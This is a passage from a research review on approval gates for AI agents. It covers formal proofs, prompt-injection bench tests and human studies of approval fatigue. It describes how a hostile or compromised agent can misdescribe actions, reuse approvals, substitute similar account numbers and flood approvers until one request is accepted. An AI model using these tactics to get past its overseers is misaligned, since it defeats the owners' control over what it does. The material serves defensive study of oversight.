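Breckenridge and colleagues proved results about a whole class of protocols by hand, while Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to check one design, ASU. In the Tamarin model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every tool call and every word of its explanation, and it sees everything the gateway returns and every signature the passkey makes.

Tamarin checked 53 lemmas in about three minutes, and each gave the result the researchers expected. Fewer than 53 of these are security guarantees, because some lemmas test deliberately weakened designs that the researchers expected to fail, and others check that ordinary approvals can succeed.

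Tamarin proved that ASU's gateway executes an action only if the owner approved that action for that request, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that anyone with the public key can check which action the owner's passkey signed. If the owner has also allowed similar later actions, those stay within the approved amount and number of uses. The proofs hold for any number of sessions.

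Some of the proofs assume that the owner decides from the gateway's card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the owner's device can enrol the owner's first passkey, and that the approval page shows the card that matches the challenge the passkey signs. Kodathala and colleagues removed each assumption in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Assumption removed | What can fail | What still holds |
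|---|---|---|
| The owner decides from the gateway's card | The owner may have meant to approve a different action | The passkey signed the exact action that ran |
| Only the owner's device can enrol the first passkey | The approval and its signature may not come from the owner | Each approval leads to at most one execution |
| The page shows the matching card | The owner may have seen a different action | A receipt shows which action the passkey signed |

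The limit of one execution needs none of these assumptions, because the gateway enforces it alone.

Two of the assumptions correspond to the conditions in Theorem 7. The page must show the owner the request truthfully, and enrolment must give the gateway the right key. ASU's proofs assume both, while Breckenridge and colleagues ask what evidence a device can provide that they hold. Kodathala and colleagues also assume an honest owner, so their proofs do not cover an owner who wants the agent to approve requests.

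The weakened designs show what each part of ASU contributes. If the gateway does not mark approvals as used, the only guarantee that fails is the limit of one execution per approval. If the owner and the gateway share a secret key instead of using a passkey, only non-repudiation fails, because the gateway could have created the approval itself. If the agent writes the card, the signature still covers the exact action, but the owner may have agreed to something else.

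Kodathala and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that also applied Tamarin to agents and found consistency problems in AP2 and three other payment protocols.

### Attention, understanding, code and policy

A formal proof can allow for careless people, but it can't show how careless real people are. Basin, Radomirović and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols*, modeled a person who may do anything except break a few simple rules. They applied the model to MP-Auth, a protocol for logging in and confirming transactions with a personal device. The login was secure for a person who followed just one rule, which was to enter the password only on the device.

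The confirmation step, in which the device shows a transaction and the person presses OK, was harder to protect. Tamarin proved it secure for someone who never makes mistakes, but found an attack on someone who presses OK without reading. Basin and colleagues considered four kinds of rule, but none of them, alone or together, prevented the attack. They proposed that the device show a fresh code beside the transaction and require the person to type it in. This makes the person look at the screen, but the researchers accept that some people will copy the code without checking the transaction.

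These models are even further from describing whether the owner understands the request. Breckenridge and colleagues represent the owner's decision as a single bit, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Their theorems hold whatever the owner decides, so the model doesn't distinguish an owner who misreads Alder Print's account number from one who checks it carefully.

The proofs are also limited to the protocol. Tamarin did not check the program that implements it, ASU's gateway, which is about 5,600 lines of Python. The model assumes, for example, that two different actions always produce different cards. Kodathala and colleagues checked this in the code with automated tests, which cover only the cases they try. A programming error elsewhere in the gateway could break a guarantee that holds in the model.

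Breckenridge and colleagues let the service decide which actions need approval. They also leave out harm from a combination of approved actions. For example, an owner might approve cancelling one order and placing another, and the agent could block the cancellation so that the owner pays for both.

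## Bench tests of approval systems

A bench test runs the approval program itself, whereas a proof covers a model of the system. Researchers send a working prototype harmless and harmful requests, use another program as the approver, and count the harmful actions that go through. They can then change one part of the design and repeat the same requests to isolate that part's effect.

These tests cannot show how many bad requests a person would catch. In some, the approver is a short set of rules with error rates that the researchers chose. In the ASU tests, for example, Kodathala and colleagues set one simulated approver to overlook a change to the name in an email address 20% of the time.

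Language models are imperfect stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and less inclined to object when the agent made a mistake. On an index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could imitate the participants in 15 security and privacy studies. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, with the lowest scores on tests of behaviour. Neither paper tested approval requests, but an approval gate relies on a person's willingness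 to object, which was weaker in the simulated customers.

### Nine approval modes in one gateway

Kodathala and colleagues built nine approval modes into ASU's gateway to compare designs fairly. Each mode leaves out a different protection, and the rest of the software stays the same.

| Mode | What the approver sees or does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | Everything |
| Chat confirmation | Answers "yes" in the agent's chat | Independence from the agent |
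| Agent-written card | Reads the agent's description on another device | A trustworthy description |
| Unbound approval | Approves a whole run or session with a passkey | Effect binding and single use |
| One-time code | Enters a code | Effect binding |
| Payee and amount | Signs after seeing only these two details | The other details on the card |
| Card on the agent's computer | Confirms a card drawn by trusted code | A second device and a signature |
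| ASU | Approves the same card on a phone with a passkey | Nothing |
| ASU without explanation | As ASU, but the card omits the agent's explanation | Nothing |

The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials, in which a hostile agent tried one technique at a time across 28 scenarios. The simulated approvers ranged from one that compares every detail to one that approves 30% of requests unread. They also used 609 pairings of a user's task with injected instructions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. An attack counted as successful only if the mock bank, mail or file service recorded the harmful action, whatever the agent reported.

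### Binding the approval to one action

Some of the scripted attacks begin after an honest approval, when the agent tries to change the approved action, reuse the approval or apply it to something else. These attacks succeeded in every trial against unbound approval and failed in every trial against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues expected this result, but it is still a useful check on the gateway's code.

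In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) tested binding at a later point, when an outside provider carries out the action. If a bank pays Alder Print but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. AID-Guard keeps the original approval open until the provider reports a final result or confirms that nothing happened. In 210 trials on payments company Stripe's test service, every outcome matched the researchers' prediction. In separate tests, the prototype blocked all 44 attacks and admitted 44 matching legitimate requests.

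The strictest version of AID-Guard, which accepts only exact matches with a list of actions the user approved beforehand, reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points. By contrast, ASU's simulated approvers let the agent complete all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The timing of approval probably explains much of the difference. ASU prompts the user after the agent has settled an action's details, while AID-Guard's users approve the list before those details are known.

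### A card that the agent does not write

Effect binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In one set of AgentDojo tests, the agent described the user's task while requesting the injected action. These requests succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%). With ASU's card, which trusted code generates from the action itself, they succeeded 3% of the time (0% to 11%). The remaining successes were all actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page.

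The 3% is a best case because the simulated approver compares the card with the one the gateway would draw for the correct action. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that this check is circular and better than any person could do. A less thorough simulated approver let a misdescribed request through in 10% of the scripted trials with ASU's card and in 100% of those with an agent-written card.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a working browser. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials with no gate and in 72% when the confirmation took its wording from the web page. None succeeded when the browser built the confirmation card from the pending action and checked that action again before sending it. This card reduced the agent's completion of legitimate tasks only slightly, from 80% with no gate to 78%.

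The simulated approver followed a different rule for the page's wording than for the accurate card, so Irshad and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole fall from 72% to zero to the card's accuracy. With the page's wording, the approver refused only requests that named an alarming action the user had not asked for, whereas with the accurate card it refused everything the software flagged as high-risk. The zero result therefore shows that the software flagged or blocked every attack in the test, but not that a person would have acted on the flags.

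### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to an automated reviewer. In bench tests of these agents, a language model that decides on the requests is the kind of approver they use in practice, rather than a substitute for a person.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine vendors on 34 requests, of which 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless but looked slightly unusual. Each model had the user's original instruction and judged every request in three forms: the agent's description, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the card alone. Each model judged each form four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

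The models refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card with the explanation. Every model improved, the weakest from 13% to 90% and the one that did best with descriptions from 52% to 100%. A more capable model could not have closed this gap using the descriptions alone, because some attacks had the same description as a harmless request. The card was least effective when the agent had substituted a plausible value, such as a similar account number, but the models still refused 88% of those requests.

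The models refused no harmless requests when they read the agent's descriptions, but they refused 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals resulted from how the researchers wrote the test. To avoid using real content, they filled the body of each message with a label such as "report placeholder". The card displayed the label but the agent's description did not, and many models that read the card concluded that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. The models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%, and all the remaining refusals concerned a single request.

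The placeholders do not explain the high catch rate. Only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of attacks mentioned them, and the catch rate would still be 92% if all 81 had been approvals.

Even a 2% rate of false refusals could be a nuisance in practice, where attacks are much rarer than in this test. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a reviewer with that rate refuses about 20 harmless requests for each attack it catches. Ordinary requests would probably cause fewer false refusals than the harmless requests in this test, which the researchers designed to look unusual.

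The 98% also does not measure how well the models would resist a determined attacker, because the researchers wrote the requests in advance and did not adapt them to each model. Adapted attacks defeated the automated reviewer in Sambrook and Sovio's keystore tests.

### No measurable gain from a second device

Approving on a phone takes more effort than approving on the computer where the agent runs. To find out what the phone adds, Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU, which shows the approval card on a phone, with the mode that shows the same card on the agent's computer. The two modes gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo comparison.

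The three differences came from ASU's "allow similar" option, which the other mode did not offer. For the approver that misses some details, the option cut one attack's success rate from 20% to zero. For the careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

This experiment could not have shown a benefit from the phone. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's screen, so the card on the computer was always accurate. A phone is useful when malware controls that screen, so the argument for using one depends on the proofs. The phone also produces a signature that an outsider can check, but this doesn't affect how often attacks succeed.

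A fairer test would let the attacker alter the computer's display and press its buttons. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worth its cost when the computer may be compromised or when the owner may have to prove the approval to someone else. They do not settle whether people also notice more on a separate device.

### Approvers who believe the agent

One simulated approver judges requests only by the agent's explanation whenever a mode shows it. With this approver, misdescribed requests succeeded 54% of the time under both ASU and an agent-written card. When the researchers removed the explanation, the rate fell to 5% (95% confidence interval 1% to 13%).

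ASU's proofs assume that the owner decides from the trusted part of the card, and this experiment shows how much the protection depends on that assumption. The language models behaved differently. Removing the explanation changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions. It is unknown which of the two a person would resemble.

Leaving out the agent's explanation is a simple remedy, but it can remove useful information. If Alder Print's bill is higher than its quote, the owner may want to know why before deciding, and the reason may appear on the card only in the agent's explanation.

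### Failure under many requests

An agent can also keep sending harmful requests until one is approved. Against the approver that misses some details, this attack succeeded in every trial with ASU's limits off and in 45% to 60% of trials with them on.

A short calculation explains why the limits help only partly. If an approver misses each bad request with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing at least one of *n* requests is

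1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the approver misses one bad request in five (*p* = 0.2), the probability of approving at least one of 30 bad requests is 99.9%. ASU blocks the agent after three refusals, and for three requests the probability is 49%, close to the measured range. If the approver missed only one bad request in 20, it would be 14%. The limit reduces the number of attempts, but whether each remaining attempt succeeds still depends on the approver.

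The calculation assumes that the approver never tires. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated one who does, using 125 actions by coding agents. The reviewer is perfect for the first *C* requests and then becomes less reliable. After ℓ requests, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions from the 65th request onwards. A gate that sent every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. A gate that sent only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest let 42% of the dangerous ones through. In this model, asking the reviewer less often is safer, up to a point. Turan notes that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and still needs testing with people.

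Kodathala and colleagues varied their own policy in a similar simulation. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gate prompted the user about everything, in 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees, and in 62% when it never prompted. The policies' ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the small difference between 35% and 31% is not a reason to prefer the second policy.

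### Weng's mediator on two sets of commands

Weng tested the prototype mediator, which works out what a computer command does before asking for approval. The test cases came from two public catalogues, which avoids the risk of a researcher writing cases that suit the software. Weng turned GTFOBins, a list of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, into 1,330 abusive commands and took 28,798 examples of normal use from tldr-pages.

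| Mediator's response | Abusive commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Let the command through without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted and named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompted and marked the command "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |

Both failures come from the mediator's list of trusted tools. Every abusive command that passed unnoticed used a listed tool, and most of the ordinary commands that the mediator could not clear used unlisted ones. Weng concludes that a mediator of this kind can adjust the balance between missed abuse and interruptions but cannot reduce one without increasing the other.

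The label "uninspectable" also gives the approver very little information, because it appeared more often on ordinary commands than on abusive ones. A warning that names a specific danger is more informative, since it appeared about three times as often on abusive commands as on ordinary ones.

Results in daily use could differ from both headline figures. Of the 133 abusive commands that passed, 85 only wrote to temporary folders and eight were harmless basic operations, while Weng counts 21 as misuse that the analyser failed to recognise. But Weng had reduced the share that passed from 15.0% to 10.0% by adding rules to the analyser, so the prototype might do worse on abuse outside the catalogue. The 87.0% may overstate the burden on a real user, because tldr-pages covers 6,503 tools and an agent probably uses a few common ones most of the time.

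The mediator missed none of the 22 attacks in a set that Weng wrote. Weng advises readers to trust the 10.0% instead, because an earlier version also scored perfectly on its author's own examples but missed common forms of abuse.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined the approval features in ten agent runtimes, including LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK. This audit needs no assumptions about the approver because it concerns what the software does before and after someone approves. The researchers tested nine runtimes and read the released code of the tenth. They could not measure every property in every runtime, and one runtime had no approval feature.

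- **Effect binding.** The researchers could measure this for eight approval features. Three ran only the approved action, one gave partial protection, and four allowed the action to change after the approval.
- **Single use.** Five features could run an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier state of the run.
- **Many requests.** None of the seven features in this test limited the number of requests. In five runtimes, a single turn by the model could create 20 pending approvals.
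- **Proof of approval.** The researchers found no runtime that produces a signed record for an outsider to check. They based this on reading the software's interfaces and not on a test.

The audit covers default features in particular versions, and developers can add the missing protections themselves. The researchers did not test the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Binding an approval to a specific action is practical, since Microsoft's agent toolkit blocked changed actions in the same researchers' tests. But a firm that built its invoice agent on one of the four weaker features would have to add that check to reliably stop an approval for 480 euros from being used to pay 4,800.

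## Experiments on whether people catch bad requests

Experiments with people are needed to measure how many bad requests approvers miss. Bench tests can only show what follows from an assumed miss rate, such as one in five. The experiments need to measure both the share of bad requests that people refuse and the share of good requests that they approve, because someone who refuses everything catches every attack but makes the agent useless.

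### Altered account numbers in online banking

Researchers studied this problem in banking long before AI agents. Confirmation by text message protects a payment only if the customer checks the account number in the message. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people do this. Participants played customers of a simulated online bank and confirmed each transfer with a code from a text message. In some transfers, the account number in the message was different from the one the participant had entered, as it would be if malware had changed the order.

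According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, participants let through 21% of the altered payments when at least five digits of the account number were different, and 61% when only one was. The text message gave the real destination each time, so a more secure screen would not have stopped these payments. AlZomai treated the 21% figure as the realistic one, presumably because a thief's account number will rarely differ from the intended one by a single digit. The participants were not spending their own money, which may have made them less careful than real customers.

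Error rates this high can undermine a rule that requires several approvers. Suppose three of five people must approve a payment, and they decide independently. If each has a 21% chance of accepting a forged payment, the chance that at least three accept it is about 7%. If each has a 61% chance, the result is about 70%, which is worse than relying on one person. A three-of-five rule helps only when each approver has a less than 50% chance of accepting a forgery.

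### Noticing that an agent has been compromised

People who work with an agent may have no particular reason to check anything, whereas the bank customers had a number to compare. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online for *Are You Sure?* and gave each of them three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. An agent that the researchers had compromised beforehand helped with every task. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

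Participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start noticed a problem 8.6% of the time. The rate was 20.0% for those who saw a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% for those whose work stopped for an alert when the agent produced suspicious output. Fewer people could say what was wrong (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alerts).

Alerts worked best when checking was easy. In a web search task, they raised the rate at which participants noticed the problem from 9.8% to 50%. In a travel task, which had more details to check, the rate rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Participants who had seen reminders or alerts but missed the problem often trusted agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

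Technical expertise did not appear to help people notice attacks. Among participants who saw the disclaimer, those with advanced technical skills noticed 6.8% of the attacks and the others noticed 9.6%. In one of the two programming tasks, no expert noticed an attack. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and assume that it is honest. But a gap of about three percentage points could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so the data do not establish that experts do worse. The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent. Its description of the method gives about 100 people for each type of warning, but its results give 183, 60 and 60.

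People who were sure they could spot problems with AI were also no better at noticing the attacks. They noticed 8.0%, and less confident people noticed 8.9%. People who trusted the agent's answers less during a task noticed 23%, compared with 7% for those who trusted them more, although noticing a fault would itself reduce trust.

Nobody asked the participants to approve or refuse a particular action, so the experiment did not test an approval gate. The 8.6% measures how often people become suspicious without being asked, and a specific request might prompt more thought. The experiment shows that an owner who only works alongside an agent is unlikely to notice that someone else is directing it.

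### One dangerous command in a coding session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, which makes this coding agent, describes a larger experiment that used real approval prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

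Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier that reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

With this many testers, chance cannot explain a gap of 75 percentage points. How far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work is less certain, for several reasons:

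- **The test environment.** The testers had no code or data of their own to lose. Some may have assumed that a command could do no harm there, or approved it to finish the job. A developer who is protecting a customer database has more reason to read. On the other hand, people who know that someone is watching often take more care than usual.
- **The single inserted command.** One bad request among many routine ones is closer to real work than a test full of attacks. But because each tester met only one, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and does not follow anyone over time. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. If careless testers moved faster and so reached the fiftieth prompt more often, part of the fall would reflect who was left and not how tired they were.
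- **The missing error rate.** Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100%.
- **The company's interest.** The announcement uses the result to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode as the default. Anthropic sells the agent and promotes auto mode as a way to let it work for longer without interruption. It also built the reviewer that the study favours.

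The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so having both check every command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few commands that the reviewer was unsure about, but this experiment did not test that. The reviewer's 89% was also measured on commands that the testers' agent would have run openly, not on attacks adapted to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

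The result also suggests that simulations have overestimated how many dangerous actions tired reviewers catch. Turan's simulated reviewer always caught at least 20% of them, but Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share even early in the session.

### Habituation and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish two processes that could produce these results, both of which contribute to approval fatigue. One is habituation, in which a person responds less and less to something they meet repeatedly without consequence. After approving 50 harmless commands, a developer may recognise the shape of the prompt and approve the next one without reading it. The other is the effort of making many decisions.

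With automation bias, by contrast, a person can read the whole request and still accept it because the agent is usually right. One student in the study by Li and colleagues checked the first few results, found them correct and trusted the rest. Other participants reasoned that an agent that did the task well must also be safe.

The two processes call for different remedies. Asking for approval less often, or making unusual requests look unusual, may reduce habituation. But this does little for someone who reads the request and approves it because of the agent's judgement. That person needs evidence from outside the agent and an easy way to check it. For instance, an owner asked to approve the Alder Print invoice could compare its account number with the one on the supplier's last paid bill.

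Fatigue can also lead people to turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which the agent's actions had gone through automatically. Some users had switched off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files. These reports cannot show how often prompts prevent damage, since people rarely report damage that was prevented.

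### A browser game with 40,000 plays

A programmer's browser game recorded far more decisions than any of the experiments, but it provides weaker evidence. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against a timer. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that the average player missed about a third of the threats, based on more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

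Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of the commands to access files outside the task, such as stored passwords. They did worst when the danger was not visible in the command itself. They also refused many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most 20% of the safe commands.

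These figures deserve less weight for several reasons. The players chose to take part, many probably after reading about the game on a programming forum, and one person could play repeatedly. The game warned them about threats and made 34% of the commands dangerous, so they were watching for attacks more closely than most people do at work. It also imposed a time limit and froze for a few seconds after each mistake. Some "threats" were debatable, because a command that reads a settings file is harmless if the file contains no passwords. The author says the game is not an academic study.

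The game is still useful for comparing different kinds of command, since players faced them all under the same conditions. Miss rates rose towards the end of a play, perhaps because players were tired or, as scalex.dev points out, because they rushed as the clock ran down.

### Whether clearer requests solve the problem

Some designers would say that people approve bad requests because the requests are hard to understand. Cryptocurrency wallets are a good place to test this because many show raw technical fields. Qin and Duan first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. When signing, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at the expiry time or the network. About two-thirds relied mainly on a familiar wallet or brand.

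In a second small study, 30 people looked at eight simulated requests. They were as willing to sign a request from a suspicious program as an ordinary request to spend a limited amount (43% in both cases), and 40% would have signed a phishing request. They also rejected more than half of the ordinary requests, which shows that they could not tell bad requests from ordinary ones rather than that they trusted everything.

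In the main experiment, 128 participants each decided on six requests. Half saw a copy of the standard screen from MetaMask, a popular wallet. The others saw the same screen with a decoder beside it, which summarised the request in plain language and gave it a colour-coded risk rating.

| Measure | Standard wallet | With the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67.9% | 84.2% |
| Signed a request for unlimited spending | 36.5% | 9.8% |
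| Signed a phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| Signed a harmless login | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Confidence in each decision (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.12 |
| Mental demand (out of 100) | 67.8 | 42.6 |
| Frustration (out of 100) | 61.2 | 38.7 |

The decoder helped people refuse bad requests and approve good ones, so it did not just make them more suspicious. They also found the work easier. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk rating, which participants mentioned more often than anything else. Someone who followed the red label without reading the explanation would have refused both dangerous requests. The label was always right in the experiment, whereas an attacker would try to get a dangerous request labelled as safe. One participant said that a wrong explanation "would be worse than no explanation".

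The decoder also made people less likely to sign an ordinary currency exchange, which it rated as medium risk. The share who signed fell from 73% to 51%. The exact sizes of all these effects are somewhat uncertain, because several of the published percentages and statistical tests fit a sample of about 103 people, not 128.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested displays that give no verdict. Some of the requests looked harmless but broke an earlier instruction. In one, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records. The approver can discover this only by connecting the request to earlier steps.

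The 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four displays. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third also included the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps. The fourth, the "ledger", contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a sentence about what the action would do.

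| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging them well helped further. The ledger reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment for differences between tasks and participants, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either display.

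Better information therefore prevents some mistakes but takes more effort. Decisions with the ledger took twice as long as with the short description, and people found the work much more demanding. A developer who faces dozens of prompts a day may not keep up that effort. Even with the ledger, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests, although they made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were bad.

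Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence. They also report mixed results from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which asked people to supervise an agent on manipulative web pages. People approved the agent's actions by letting a recording play on and objected by skipping. Supervision helped them avoid manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

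### Whether fewer requests solve the problem

If people tire of prompts, designers can send fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared two ways of reducing prompts against requiring approval of every action. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond them.

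The first group had to approve each action. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the participant for approval. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
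|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model filters the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

Neither design with fewer prompts improved protection. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who set their own rules than among people who were asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead did so automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked.

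It is not clear why this group approved so much. Yan notes that its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, so the approval rates are not strictly comparable. People may also have felt that they had already made the important decisions when they set their rules. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an owner's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a gate protects them.

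An unrequested action is not the same as an attack, and approving one is not always a mistake. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Comparing people's approvals with their own earlier answers is a stricter test. Before the simulated day, some people had said that the agent should never take a particular action. Under their rules, 56 of those actions later came to them as requests for approval, and they approved 24.

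The experiment is a limited test of fatigue, because 18 prompts are few compared with what a programmer might see in a day. Asking people less often might help more after several hours of work. Still, the experiment suggests that asking less often will not help much when bad requests look useful, because the difficulty is then in judging the requests rather than staying alert.

### How rare the bad requests are

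Most of these experiments contained far more bad requests than an owner would see in ordinary use. People search harder when they expect to find something, so the participants may have been unusually alert.

| Experiment and display | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 76% |
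| Yan, approve every action | 39% | 60% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | 34% | 66% |
| Qin and Duan, standard wallet | 33% | 65% |
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 14% |

The detection rate was by far the lowest in the experiment with the rarest attacks. This fits the idea that people stop looking when they seldom find anything, but the comparison cannot prove it because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and stakes. None of them varied only the share of bad requests, a test that Hossain and colleagues recommend as a next step. In Yan's study, the filter raised the share of bad requests from 39% to 70% without improving detection, but both shares were high.

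An automated reviewer would have to be very selective to make bad requests nearly as common in real work as in these experiments. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and the reviewer passes on 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the harmless ones to the owner. The owner then sees about 51 requests for every 1,000 actions. Only about one in 57 of those requests is bad, still a much lower rate than in any of the experiments except Anthropic's, and a tenth of the bad actions never reach the owner.

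### Predicting what a person would choose

A program could reduce the number of prompts further by learning how the owner usually answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for requests to share personal data. They asked 203 people about imagined situations in which an assistant would pass information, such as a passport number, to a travel service or another tool. They then trained a system to predict each person's firm answers, "always share" and "never share", from that person's other answers and those of similar people.

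The system's predictions were right 85.1% of the time, 15.8 percentage points better than a program that always answered "share" would have done on the same data (69.3%). With no earlier answers from a person, the system was right only 66.9% of the time. Answers about one to four situations raised this by 10.8 percentage points. When the system answered only the quarter of requests it was most sure about, its accuracy reached 94.4%, but the person would have had to decide the rest.

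The system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold. This mistake is worse than withholding data they wanted to share, because nobody can take back a passport number once a stranger has it. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because it left out every case in which the person had answered "ask me next time".

Even a perfect prediction of a person's decision would repeat that person's errors. Wu and colleagues mixed some unneeded data into the requests. Participants who recognised it as unneeded shared it about 38% of the time, but those who thought the task required it shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that learns from such answers would overshare too. It also cannot recognise a forgery from the owner's past approvals alone. If an owner has approved every Alder Print invoice for two years, the best prediction is that the owner will approve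 a forged one too.

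## Usage records from deployed systems

Vendors' usage records cover real work, where a wrong approval can destroy something the user needs. But vendors, unlike researchers running an experiment, usually don't know which requests were bad. The records are therefore much better evidence of how often people approve requests than of how well they judge them.

### Browser warnings before and after a redesign

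The largest early records of this kind concern browser security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that a connection is secure, the figures were a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Both SSL rates are well below the one given by Wang and colleagues, who write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them.

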